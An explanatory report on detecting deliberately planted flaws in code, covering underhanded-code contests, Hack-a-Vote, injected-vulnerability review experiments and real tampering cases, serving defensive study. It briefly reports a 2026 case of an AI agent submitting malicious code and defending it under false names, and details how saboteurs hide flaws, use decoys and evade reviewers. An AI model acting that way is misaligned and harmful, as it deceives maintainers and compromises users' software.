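Wheeler wrote his study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that advises the US government. He wanted to know whether simple precautions would expose underhanded code, and tried them on the Obfuscated V entries. Horn had published 41 programs, each with a brief explanation of its trick, and Wheeler first had to find the lines responsible. Four of the explanations were wrong, misleading or unmatched by the published code:

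- Ryan Cumings's entry did contain a digit 0 in place of a letter O, as the organisers wrote, but a different error caused the miscount.
- The trick described for Geir Thomassen's entry was not in the code, which appeared to count correctly.
- Travis Fisher's code was sound, because his attack was in a compiler command that the site had not published.
- The explanation for Brad Grzesiak's entry, "gets instead of equals", seemed to refer to a C function called `gets`. He had actually used `=`, which assigns a value, where he needed `==`, which compares two values.

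Cumings's entry is the clearest case of a misreading. The organisers found a real oddity but missed the flaw that mattered, even though they knew there was one to find. Dan Carpenter did the same with the RapidIO patch, but he did not know it contained a flaw.

Wheeler excluded Thomassen's program and tested five countermeasures on the other 40 programs, two of which were his own contest entries. The counts below come from his entry-by-entry results.

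| Countermeasure | Entries countered | Basis for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on many warnings in gcc, a widely used C compiler | 15 | Ran the compiler |
| Restrict `#define`, which lets a programmer give words in the code new meanings | 9 | Judged from the code |
| Ban names that look like digits, such as a lowercase L | 8 | Judged from the code |
| Run the program with Address Sanitizer, which detects many memory errors | 5 | Predicted, without running it |
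| Colour the code and reformat its comments, to expose code disguised as a comment | 2 | Judged from the code |

Together, the five countermeasures worked against 30 of the 40 entries (75%), with some overlap. Another entry should have triggered a compiler warning about misleading indentation, but a bug in gcc prevented it. Wheeler thought six of the remaining nine would make a human reviewer suspicious, for instance because they used very unusual constructions. By his count, only three entries (7.5%) would get past both the countermeasures and an initial review, or four with the gcc bug.

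Three entries got past Wheeler's countermeasures, which stopped both of the contest's winners. One filled in only part of a table. Another read large numbers as if they were smaller ones, a trick similar to Åkesson's but simpler. The third checked twice for a lowercase "n" when it should have checked for "n" and "N". The judges had given these entries 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7 points out of 10, so their scores were a poor guide to what would get past the countermeasures. The repeated "n" is unimpressive, but it would be very easy to pass off as a typing mistake.

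The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The compiler flagged 15 entries, or 37.5%, and the rest of the total depends on Wheeler's judgement of what a rule or tool would do. He also chose the countermeasures after studying the entries. He concedes that this could seem unfair, but says he only meant to show that simple measures can often expose such code. The contest didn't ask entrants to evade the measures, but a real attacker could run the same compiler before submitting code. Wheeler's answer is to publish some countermeasures and keep the details of others secret.

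Many entries drew correct warnings about unrelated mistakes. Wheeler rightly did not count these as detections, since a programmer could fix the mistakes and leave the attack in place. He did not measure false alarms on ordinary code, but he cites a study in which Les Hatton applied the 2004 edition of MISRA C, a set of coding rules from the motor industry, to real programs. Hatton judged the ratio of real faults to false alarms unacceptably low. Defenders of the rules reply that the rules exist to prevent errors, and that a programmer should have to justify a dangerous construction even when it happens to be correct.

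Ordinary testing might do more than any of the five. Of the 40 programs, 31 cheated regardless of the date, and Wheeler notes that good tests could expose all such programs. The other nine, which cheated only on election day, are closer to what a careful attacker would write.

Wheeler found that the flaws became easier to spot as he went on. This may be because he had started with the higher-scoring entries in each category. He also thought that reading underhanded code teaches people to recognise it, though one reader's impression can't settle that, and he suggested training reviewers on samples. Even with practice, he missed a clue in a Python program whose trick depends on a misleading comment. His editor coloured the code, but he did not notice the change of colour. He also wrote in his write-up that one vote-counting program uses `b+=l;` instead of `b+=l;`, but both versions contain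 the letter L, so they are identical.

In Wheeler's own words, the study is not "the last word at all on this topic".

### When the screen shows something else

In all these examples, a careful enough reader could find the flaw in the text on the screen. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson showed in *Trojan Source* (2021) that an attacker can make the displayed text misleading. Unicode, the standard system for encoding text, has invisible characters that control display order when a text mixes a right-to-left script such as Arabic with a left-to-right one. If an attacker puts these characters in a comment or quoted text, an editor will display the code in a different order from the one the compiler reads. A security check may then look active even though the compiler treats it as part of a comment and skips it.

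They also described a variant that uses look-alike letters. The Latin H and a Cyrillic letter look the same in most fonts, so an attacker can define a second function whose name seems identical to that of a trusted one. Wheeler had warned of such substitutions a year earlier, using the Greek capital alpha and the Latin A as an example, and had suggested that projects allow only basic English characters in code. That rule would block both attacks, but it would inconvenience programmers who write comments in other languages.

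Toolmakers responded quickly to the invisible characters. The Rust compiler began to reject them in comments and quoted text by default, GitHub began to show a warning on files that contain them, and gcc added a warning too. A program can search for a short list of characters far more reliably than it can recognise a bad comparison. The attack is also hard to pass off as an accident, because a programmer writing in English has no obvious need for a hidden right-to-left mark in a password check.

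### Why the contests give no detection rate

No contest counted how many of the planted flaws its readers recognised. Craver's judges first read each 2015 entry without its author's explanation, but his results don't include how many flaws they found that way. The published sample is also unrepresentative, because the Underhanded C website shows the winners, runners-up and a few others, and leaves out most of the entries that failed to hide their flaws. Horn published weak entries as well, but nobody recorded how many readers each one fooled.

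The judges also knew that every program was supposed to contain a flaw, so their task was closer to a code audit than to code review. The contests did not deliberately include sound programs, so they could not measure false alarms. Thomassen's program may have produced a false alarm by accident, unless the site posted the wrong file. *Hack-a-Vote* (Bannet, Price and colleagues, 2004) describes a university exercise that came closer to a measurement, in which students searched their classmates' voting software for malicious code.

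It is also hard to say how well contest tricks would work in a real project. Contestants design the whole program around the flaw, as Åkesson did with his smoothing, while an employee usually has to fit a flaw into code that other people wrote and test. But a judge has only 66 lines to read and knows that something is wrong with them, while a reviewer at work may have thousands of lines of surrounding code and no such warning. Contests also reward novelty. Solidity (2022) promised more points for original ideas than for known back doors, but a real attacker can reuse old tricks that still work.

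Contest entries are also a doubtful test of AI reviewers. Many of the programs have been online for years, often beside an explanation of the flaw, and a language model may have been trained on both. If it identifies the missing header in Åkesson's code, it may be reproducing his explanation. New, unpublished entries would be a fairer test. Thomassen's program allows a crude check for memorisation, because the contest's results page still describes a trick that the code doesn't contain. An AI reviewer that reports this trick is probably repeating the page.

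## Voting software reviewed with planted bugs inside

Two exercises with voting software came closer than the contests to testing what reviewers find. In 2003, students at Rice University planted flaws in a small voting program called Hack-a-Vote and then searched each other's versions for them. In 2007, Ka-Ping Yee planted bugs in Pvote, a voting program he had kept very small so that people could review it, and experts then read the code. Both exercises were code audits rather than code review, and the reviewers knew that flaws might have been planted.

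### The Hack-a-Vote assignment

Hack-a-Vote imitates the paperless voting machines that American election officials were adopting after the 2000 presidential election. It has about 2,000 lines of Java. A voter types a four-digit PIN into a terminal, and the program immediately cancels the PIN so that nobody can reuse it. The voter then chooses a candidate in each race and confirms the choices. When the election closes, the program shuffles the ballots so that nobody can match them to voters by their order, then saves them and displays the totals.

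Bannet and colleagues originally wrote the program with about 150 lines of cheating code in one file, to demonstrate how easily someone could rig a voting machine. They removed that code and gave the clean version to a graduate computer security class, whose students worked in pairs. For two weeks, each pair played programmers paid by a criminal organisation to rig an election without getting caught. They could use any attack as long as they could explain how it would escape detection. Each pair then had one week to find any serious security flaws in the altered programs of two other pairs. The article doesn't give the number of pairs, but Bannet and colleagues thank 12 students by name, which would make six pairs.

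The students were not allowed to compare an altered program with the original. A standard file-comparison tool would have marked every changed line, which the researchers thought would give the students more power than a real auditor has. The students instead relied on their memory of the clean code, which they had just spent two weeks altering.

Unlike an auditor, a code reviewer starts with a diff, which shows what changed. *Course investigates vote tampering* (Youngblood, 2008) reports that Dan Wallach, who taught the course, came to think from later classes that auditors were more likely to find added code than to notice that code was missing. One Hack-a-Vote team left out the step that shuffles the ballots. An auditor has to remember that the step should exist, whereas a diff would show the deleted lines and the reviewer would only have to ask why the author had removed them.

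### What the students planted

The most direct attacks changed the votes. One team's program added votes for a chosen party, but only on terminals numbered above two, because the team expected testers to use at most two. Another team's program started changing votes only after voters had cast a certain number of ballots. Like the entries in the Obfuscated V contest that miscounted only on election day, these programs could pass a short test. The second team also kept the favoured candidate's name out of the code. Its program used Java to turn names into numbers called hash codes, then compared them with a number the students had worked out in advance.

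In a subtler attack, the students left the counting code alone and changed how the program tells candidates apart. Hack-a-Vote keeps its totals in a table with one entry per candidate, and Java uses two small routines to decide whether two candidates belong in the same entry. The students rewrote both so that two candidates matched if the second candidate's name began with the first's. In a race between "Ann Lee" and "Ann Leeson", one would receive all the votes for both and the other would be missing from the results.

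Several teams planted flaws that let people vote without a valid PIN or more than once. Two of the secret PINs were 10 and 1776, which would not look out of place because the program already used those numbers for other reasons. Another team made the PINs predictable by using the current second of the hour as the seed, or starting value, for the random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, and there were only 3,600 possible seeds. A voter who knew two PINs issued close together could try every seed, find the right one and work out further PINs. The team also made 20 PINs valid at a time while the official's screen showed 10, so that nobody would see a PIN disappear when a cheater used it.

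Other attacks disabled machines or revealed how people had voted. In one program, a routine called "shuffle" did nothing. In another, a PIN containing a letter crashed the console that checked everyone's PINs, so no one else could vote.

The students hid many of their bugs in ordinary features of Java. One team gave a variable the same name as an important part of the program, `BallotControl`. The line `BallotControl.saveVotes()` then looked like a call to the trusted code but ran the team's replacement. Entrants in the first Solidity contest later used a similar trick. Other teams caused errors on purpose, because an error makes Java jump to a different part of the program, which could skip a security check.

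### What the auditors found

Two pairs audited each program. All but one of the planted flaws were found by at least one pair, and about two-thirds were found by both.

Bannet and colleagues don't say how many flaws there were, though they describe more than a dozen. If there were 15, both pairs would have found 10 of them, only one pair would have found 4, and neither would have found the last. With two pairs looking for each flaw, the students would have had 30 chances to find one and succeeded in 24, a detection rate of 80% for a single pair. The assumed total makes little difference, because the same calculation gives 79% for 12 flaws and 81% for 20.

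The second audit raised the share of flaws found from 80% to about 93% in this example. If the two pairs' misses were independent, the expected share would be 96%. The difference is less than one flaw out of 15, which is too small to show whether some flaws were hard for everybody or each pair just overlooked different ones.

The flaw that all four auditors missed was an extra command-line option, a setting typed when starting the program. It cut a voting terminal off from the console that checks PINs. The article doesn't explain why nobody found it. Programs often have such options for testing, so it may have looked like part of the original. A programmer could also plausibly deny bad intent by saying she had added it to see what happens when the network fails.

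The auditors also did not always understand the flaws they found. They noticed the rewritten routines that merged two candidates but did not work out that a candidate would disappear from the results. The attack contained a mistake, which may have made it harder to analyse. The case still counts as a success in the detection rate because the auditors recognised that the code was wrong. But an auditor who could only call the code odd would have a weaker case in a real dispute over whether to delay an election.

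The article gives no count of false alarms. As in the contests, there were no clean programs for an overcautious auditor to flag by mistake. A pair that knows an attack is present can keep reading until it finds one, but a real auditor has to decide when to stop without knowing whether there is anything to find.

Later classes repeated the exercise, but the published accounts give no figures. In 2008 Bannet's co-author Wallach said that students "often, but not always, find the hacks". He sounded more pessimistic in the Houston Press, saying that many of the subtle ones escape detection. That is hard to reconcile with the first class, in which only one flaw escaped both audits. Later students may have hidden their flaws better, or he may have meant flaws that a single team missed.

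### Planting bugs to test one's own reviewers

Programmers had planted bugs in their own software long before Hack-a-Vote, usually to estimate how many accidental ones remained. Harlan Mills described the method at IBM in 1972. If a team plants 10 bugs and its testers find 8, the testers seem to find about 80% of the bugs. If they also find 4 accidental bugs, the program probably had about 5, and one remains.

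The estimate depends on the planted bugs being as hard to find as the accidental ones. A manager who plants obvious bugs will get a detection rate that is too high and will conclude that the program has few bugs left. Anyone who uses planted flaws to prepare for an attack has the same problem, but their flaws must be as hard to find as the attacker's, and nobody has a sample of the attacker's flaws for comparison.

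McConnell (1997) warns that teams commonly forget to remove planted bugs, or introduce new errors while removing them. He recommends planting a bug only by adding one or two lines, which are safe to delete later. But if Wallach is right that auditors find additions more easily than deletions, this advice restricts the test to the easier kind of flaw. A project could avoid this conflict by testing reviewers on a separate copy that it never releases, as Rice did.

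Another method needs no planted bugs, only two reviewers who work separately. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, examine capture-recapture models, which biologists devised to estimate animal populations. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later sees how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. If most do, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake. In the same way, if two reviewers report nearly the same bugs, they have probably found most of them. The simplest version of the estimate is

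total bugs = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Briand and colleagues note that few studies have compared such predictions with the number of bugs actually left. Hack-a-Vote allows a rough comparison. In the example with 15 flaws, each pair finds 12 on average and both find 10, so the estimate is 12 × 12 ÷ 10 = 14.4. Together the pairs have found 14, which leaves an estimated 0.4 flaws undiscovered when there is actually one. That error is small, but it would grow if an attacker had planted flaws that every reviewer misses, because the reviewers would still agree closely on the other flaws and the program would look safe.

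### Experts and a very small program

The students were imperfect substitutes for professional auditors because they had other courses and only a week to read two programs, and some probably had little auditing experience. The Pvote review used experts instead. Pvote's author had also designed the program for review, whereas Hack-a-Vote was small because it was a simplified demonstration.

Yee's planted bugs also tested the reviewers. When experts report no serious faults in a program, either there are none or the experts missed them, and the report does not show which. If the experts find the planted bugs, it is more reassuring when they report no other serious faults.

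This report does not include the length of Pvote's code, the number of reviewers, the hours they spent, the number and difficulty of the bugs, or which bugs the reviewers found. Without these details, the result can't be judged or compared with the students' 80% detection rate. The two exercises can be compared only in how they were set up.

The two exercises differ in who planted the flaws and who looked for them. The Rice students had known the program for two weeks at most, while Yee had written Pvote himself and knew where a reader was likely to go wrong, which made him more like a malicious insider. But he had less reason to defeat his reviewers, because he meant Pvote to be easy to review, while the students were competing to fool their classmates. An organisation that repeats the test could ask someone else who knows the code well to plant the flaws, and reward that person for each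 one the reviewers miss.

### What a miss means under these conditions

The auditors had better conditions than most reviewers do. The Hack-a-Vote code was clean and well commented, the auditors already knew it, and the rules forbade teams to rewrite large parts of it. The auditors also knew to look for sabotage. Later experiments with developers test how much such a warning helps, but it at least removes the most common reason for missing an attack, which is not thinking to look for one.

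Real voting software was much larger: the Diebold voting machine, then in wide use, had more than 50,000 lines of code. At the students' pace of 4,000 lines a week, one pair would need over 12 weeks to read it once. That estimate is optimistic, because a flaw in a large program can depend on code the auditor read two months earlier. Bannet and colleagues quote an employee of a company that had reviewed the Diebold code, who put the chance of malicious code going undetected at 99.9%. The figure deserves little weight, because it seems to be his opinion rather than a test result.

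Human reviewers might still exceed 80% in other settings. A professional might do better than two students, and a reviewer with a diff doesn't have to search 2,000 lines to find what changed. The misses are more useful evidence than the successes. When a hurried reviewer overlooks a flaw in a large program, the cause may be the hurry or the size, and either might be fixable. The four students who missed the command-line option had a short, tidy program and a clear warning, so their failure must owe more to the difficulty of telling a harmful line from a harmless one. Successes are harder to generalize from, because a flaw that forewarned auditors find in a week may still get past a colleague who spends half an hour on the code.

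Bannet and colleagues concluded that elections should not depend on reading the code correctly. They wanted each machine to print a paper record that the voter could check and the software could not alter afterwards. Officials could then count the paper, so a flaw that every auditor had missed could not change the result unnoticed.

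## Experiments in which developers review code with injected vulnerabilities

The Hack-a-Vote auditors knew that somebody had tampered with the code. Reviewers at work seldom get such a warning, and later experiments with developers have measured how much it helps. Researchers inject a vulnerability (a flaw that weakens security) into some code, have many developers review it separately, and calculate the detection rate for each flaw. In the experiments by Braz and her colleagues, the rates ranged from 3% to 81%, depending on the flaw and on what the reviewers had been told.

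### Thirty developers and seven vulnerabilities

Charoenwet and colleagues describe a controlled study from 2013 in which Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to find vulnerabilities injected into a small web application called Anchor CMS. The developers examined the program rather than a change to it, so this was a code audit.

The program had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. In SQL injection, text that a user types becomes part of a command to the database. In cross-site scripting, text from one user runs as code in another user's browser. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend.

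None of the 30 developers found all seven flaws. In the Hack-a-Vote exercise, a pair of students had roughly an 80% chance of finding each flaw. At that rate, each developer would have had a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of finding all seven, and about six of the 30 would be expected to do so. At 60% per flaw, the expected number is less than one. A single hired developer therefore probably did worse than a pair of students, unless one of the seven flaws was much harder to find than the rest.

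Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of their apparent skill may be a greater readiness to report things. A company that chose its security reviewers by the number of flaws they found would tend to choose people who also raise more false alarms.

### A textbook flaw and an unfamiliar one

*Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment closer to everyday code review. The researchers recruited people through programmers' forums, social media and their own contacts, and said only that the study aimed to improve code review. They kept the results of 146 participants, of whom 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed one change, about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The screen resembled Gerrit, a widely used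 review tool, and showed all the code needed to recognise the flaw.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two versions. The first contained an SQL injection vulnerability in the code that looks up an employee. The program puts whatever the user types between quotation marks and asks the database for every row with that employee number. Typing `' or '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds an alternative condition, that 1 equals 1, which is always true, so the database returns every employee.

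The second version had a flaw in a very short routine that calculates what an employee pays for extra holiday days. The routine multiplies the number of days by a price but never checks that the number is positive, so an employee who "buys" minus five days receives money.

Both flaws come from failing to check what the user typed. SQL injection is a standard textbook example that experienced programmers recognize on sight, but reviewers have to think of the attack themselves to find the holiday flaw.

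Of the 80 participants who received the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Of the other 66, 14 found the holiday flaw (21%, though the paper's text gives 18%). The detection rate was about three times as high for the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues write that reviewers were seven times more likely to find it, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it).

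Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, a mishandled edge case, which 52% of participants found. Braz and colleagues found no significant link between finding that bug and finding the vulnerability, so carelessness alone does not explain why participants missed the vulnerability.

The researchers then asked participants about their security habits and told them that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its type. Those who had missed it could look again. Of these, 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the holiday flaw. In all, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never found the vulnerability in their change, and 45 of those 60 had the holiday flaw.

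The experiment had no group that reread the code without the warning, so a second reading alone might have helped. None of the 70 participants who missed the ordinary bug the first time reported it the second time, which suggests that rereading alone did little, although by then they were looking for something else.

Eight people who missed the holiday flaw said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. An attacker could cause this mix-up by adding an obvious mistake near the real flaw, so that a suspicious reviewer finds the mistake and stops looking. Judging by these explanations, such a decoy might work on some reviewers, though the experiment was not designed to test one.

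### A plain instruction and a checklist

Project maintainers don't know which changes contain a vulnerability, but they can tell reviewers to look for security problems in every change. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this instruction on 150 participants, using a 160-line change that registers new users of a website.

The change had two injected vulnerabilities. If saving a new user failed, the program wrote the whole database command to a log, including the user's email address and password data, which anyone with access to the log could read. The program also used MD5 to scramble passwords before storing them. MD5 is very fast, so an attacker who steals the scrambled passwords can quickly test guesses against them.

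The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first got no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The third got the same instructions and a checklist of 22 questions, shortened from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. The fourth group's checklist had seven questions, all relevant to the change. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

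| Group | Found the logging flaw | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-question checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues' figures imply that the instruction roughly tripled the proportion of participants who found at least one of the two flaws, from 24% (8 of 33) without it to 72% (84 of 117) across the three instructed groups. They describe the instructed participants as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this too is an odds ratio.

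Neither checklist produced a significant improvement over the plain instruction. This is surprising for the short one, which was close to a list of hints. Many participants seem to have lacked the knowledge to answer the checklist questions, such as whether an algorithm is strong enough. One who had a checklist wrote that he had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice.

The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from checklists. The detection rate for MD5 was 7 percentage points higher with the short checklist than with the instruction alone, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 28. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 thought it had helped, though some of them had already found a flaw without it. A project has good reason to start with the instruction, which takes almost no effort, but the evidence for adding a checklist is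 much weaker.

The two experiments suggest that, for three of the flaws, about half of the misses happened because reviewers weren't thinking about security. The other half remained even when reviewers were looking. After the 2021 warning, 46% of those who had missed the SQL injection found it. The 2022 detection rates imply that the instruction helped about 45% of the people who would otherwise have missed the logging flaw to find it, and about 50% for MD5. For the holiday flaw, only 13% of those who had missed it found it after the warning.

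Participants' explanations fit this division. Some said they had been reading for structure or correctness, and others had never heard of the problem. One assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Bacchelli, who worked on both experiments, similarly warned in The Daily Swig's *The road to DevSecOps isn’t always the smoothest*, when discussing his survey with Braz, that developers may disregard security because they believe another team or another part of the program takes care of it.

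Reviewers don't always know why they missed a flaw, and eye tracking could help check their explanations. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of how people review code labelled as written by a language model, treats a pause of more than 200 milliseconds as a sign that the reader is processing the code. If a reviewer's eyes never stop on the line containing MD5, he missed the flaw through inattention, and an instruction could help him. If they stop there but he doesn't report the flaw, he probably didn't know that MD5 was weak and needs training.

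As in Hack-a-Vote, nobody in either Braz experiment reviewed code without planted flaws, so neither experiment shows whether the extra detections came with more false alarms. The Anchor CMS result is a reason for caution, because reviewers told to look for security flaws may report more false alarms as well as more real flaws. A better test would give half the participants a clean version of the code and count the warnings from both groups.

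### Which security flaws escape in real projects

Experiments can test only a few flaws at a time. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied a wider range in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, using review records from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They compared 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers approved code containing one. As far as anyone knows, all of these defects were accidental.

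To find the successes, they searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words, then read the results. To find the failures, they traced 239 defects that the project fixed later back to the changes that introduced them. The table shows some of the types they compared.

| Type of defect | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
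| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of code that runs at the same time | 182 | 23 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a memory area | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty check of input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control of who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of something after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

These figures are not catch rates, because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways. The 58% of the sample that reviewers caught depends on how thorough each search was. Only the differences between vulnerability types are informative, and Paul and colleagues attribute them to how much code a reviewer has to read. A reviewer can recognise a dangerous function from its name, and a few lines are often enough to show that a program never releases some memory. To see that a program uses memory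 after releasing it, the reviewer may need to follow that memory through code outside the diff.

This explanation is plausible, but the search probably exaggerated the contrast. Its 105 words included "race", "deadlock", "leak" and the names of several dangerous functions, so it was good at finding comments about those problems. It would miss a comment such as "can this number be negative?", which catches a missing input check without using any of the words. Paul and colleagues argue that overlooked comments don't affect their results, but that is true only if the search overlooked every type of defect about equally often. The perfect score for dangerous functions probably also arose because reviewers can object to such a function whether or not an attacker could exploit it, while a harmless use that they overlook will never appear in a list of later security defects.

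Even so, reviewers caught 3 use-after-free flaws and missed 62, which is a very wide gap. Wu and Lu planted this type of flaw in the kernel. They counted only use-after-free bugs, so the kernel's low catch rate for concurrency bugs may not contradict the Chromium OS result.

*SeRe* (2026), which presents a new collection of security-related review comments, summarises other field studies. In one, reviewers often flagged concurrency errors and unreleased resources but often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The detection rate for SQL injection was 65% in the 2021 experiment, perhaps because the whole query was visible in one short routine. In a large web application, the user's text may pass through several files before it reaches the database, and the diff may show only one of them.

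Flaws caught in review can also indicate whose work reviewers read most critically. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014), by Bosu, Carver and colleagues, examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, or about one in 650. According to Paul and colleagues, who borrowed the method, a change counted only if a reviewer had raised the problem, so the 413 exclude any vulnerable changes that reviewers missed.

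More experienced contributors wrote most of the 413 vulnerable changes, but they also write more code. A change by a less experienced contributor was 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be among them. Newcomers presumably make more mistakes, but reviewers may also read their work more closely, and the data can't separate the two explanations. If reviewers do read newcomers' work more closely, a trusted contributor could plant a flaw with less risk than these figures suggest.

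Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched files in several directories. An attacker could exploit this by mixing the flaw with edits across directories. But the odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high when the author had presented the change as a bug fix. This suggests that reviewers may read small fixes, which Wu and Lu used to disguise their flaws, more carefully than other changes.

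### Experience and additional reviewers

There is only weak evidence that more senior reviewers are better at catching planted flaws. Edmundson and colleagues found that more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. In the 2021 experiment, years of professional development experience had no significant effect on detection, but participants did better if they reviewed code often or said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code. In the 2022 experiment, considering vulnerabilities while coding was again linked to success, but only for the logging flaw.

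In the Chromium OS data, reviewers who had completed more reviews were in fact slightly less likely to catch a security defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that heavy reviewing causes fatigue or leaves less time for each change. Projects may also give their most experienced reviewers the most difficult changes, which would make those reviewers look worse than they are. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect if they had experience with the file, or if they and the author had a history of reviewing each other's work. The benefit of that history may not hold for a hostile author, because the result comes from honest authors, whose weak points a regular reviewer gets to know.

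Adding reviewers looks more promising in theory. If each reviewer has probability *p* of recognising a flaw and they work independently, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers recognises it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the holiday flaw, *p* was 21% without a warning, so reaching a 90% chance would take ten reviewers. Edmundson and colleagues also concluded that a piece of code needs several reviewers, and Braz and colleagues report this as a reason manual review can be expensive and impractical.

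Instructing reviewers can improve detection as much as adding many more reviewers. Without the instruction, 3% of participants found the logging flaw, and at that rate a project would need 75 reviewers for a 90% chance of detecting it. With the instruction, 46% found it, and a project would need four. The 75 is very uncertain because only one uninstructed participant found the flaw, but even if the true uninstructed rate were 16%, about the highest figure consistent with the result, the project would need 14.

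In real projects, extra reviewers seem to help much less than the formula predicts. Paul and colleagues found no significant effect from the number of reviewers. *SeRe* cites a study by Thompson and Wagner of 3,126 open-source projects, which also found that the number of reviewers had little impact, though more thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities. Risky changes may attract more reviewers, which would hide some of the benefit. The formula also assumes that each reviewer finds flaws independently of the others. But colleagues often have the same training and gaps in knowledge, and someone who sees that another person has approved a change may only skim it. A second reviewer would probably add more if they came from another team and read the change before seeing anyone else's comments.

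### What carries over to a hostile author

The researchers injected standard types of vulnerability that they meant people to be able to find. Before the 2022 experiment, two security engineers read the change and found both flaws. In both Braz experiments, the reviewer could see all the relevant code. An attacker would choose a less familiar flaw and rely on code that the diff doesn't show, which probably lowers the detection rate more than any other difference between these experiments and a real attack. In the 2021 experiment, the rate fell from 65% to 21% when the flaw had no well-known pattern, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

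The participants also had no author to reassure them about the change. A reviewer may doubt his own objection before he doubts a respected colleague. Three participants in the 2021 experiment had noticed the SQL injection but weren't sure it was a problem until the warning came. A good explanation from the author might have persuaded them that it wasn't, so this difference should also lower the detection rate in real reviews.

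Other differences probably make the detection rates in these experiments too low. The participants had no stake in the code and would never have to maintain it, and their reward for finishing was a five-dollar donation to charity. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people may pay more attention to their own projects, where more depends on the result. They also know the surrounding program, and the Chromium OS results suggest that familiarity with a file helps.

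However, real projects get careless reviews, while the researchers could exclude participants who skipped the task or hardly tried. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, only 150 remained in the results, all of them willing to finish an unpaid review and a long questionnaire. Reviewers at work also have deadlines. Allon Mureinik, an engineering manager in Synopsys's software security division, told The Daily Swig that reviewers under pressure probably fall back on what they know best, which for most of them isn't security. His division sold tools for finding such flaws, but his point is reasonable. These differences probably make real reviews less effective than the experiments suggest, which may cancel much of the advantage of having a stake in the code.

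The participants had to find the flaws by reading the code. In many projects, automatic checks would flag MD5 or a query built from user input before any reviewer saw the change. These checks should raise the share of careless attacks that a project stops, but they help less against an attacker who runs the same checks first.

The benefit of a security instruction may also fade. Participants in the 2022 experiment followed it for only one change, which did contain vulnerabilities. A reviewer who receives the same instruction every day will mostly read sound code and may look less carefully over time. After a year, reviewers would probably fall short of the 46% and 61% rates, even for flaws as ordinary as these.

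No one has measured how large these effects are, so the experiments can't be used to calculate a detection rate for flaws planted by attackers. For a skilled insider whose reviewer has no reason to be suspicious, the 21% detection rate for the holiday flaw is a more sensible starting point than the 65% for SQL injection, and the true rate could easily be lower.

An insider could also easily pass these flaws off as mistakes. If a reviewer objected to MD5, the insider could say that she had copied old code. The holiday flaw would suit her even better, because she could profit from it directly and a reviewer who noticed it would take it for a forgotten check.

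## Real cases of tampering by trusted people and impostors

In the Braz experiments, every participant had the flawed change on screen, but a real attacker may be able to hide a change from reviewers altogether. An intruder who altered a copy of the Linux kernel in 2003 did this, and in 2024 a maintainer of the compression software xz Utils hid the part of a back door that activated the rest. A lottery official who rigged draws for years probably hid his changes too. In a fourth case, from July 2026, an AI agent submitted malicious code in public and argued for it under false names.

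### A false entry in a copy of the kernel

In 2003 kernel developers kept the master copy of their source code in BitKeeper. Some of them disliked that system, so the project also offered a clone in an older one, CVS. On 5 November Larry McVoy, who had founded the company behind BitKeeper, noticed a change in the clone that had no pointer to a record of approval. According to Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, nobody had approved the change, the master did not contain it, and someone had apparently broken into the CVS server to insert it. The log falsely listed David Miller, a long-standing kernel developer, as the change's author.

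The intruder had added two lines to a function that lets a program wait for something to happen. The lines gave full control of the machine to any program that used a certain combination of options, but they looked like a check that rejected that combination as invalid. The difference was that the intruder had written `=` (assign) instead of `==` (compare). Programmers often make this slip by accident, but according to InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013), the function had no reason to deal with a user's identity. A reader who asked what the line was for would therefore not have been fooled.

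Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* (2003) credited the scripts that copied code from BitKeeper to CVS with detecting the change. It advised anyone who had copied the clone "since yesterday" to refresh it, so the change had probably been there for about a day. Another kernel developer, Andreas Dilger (2003), thanked McVoy for the "paranoia" that had made him add extra checks.

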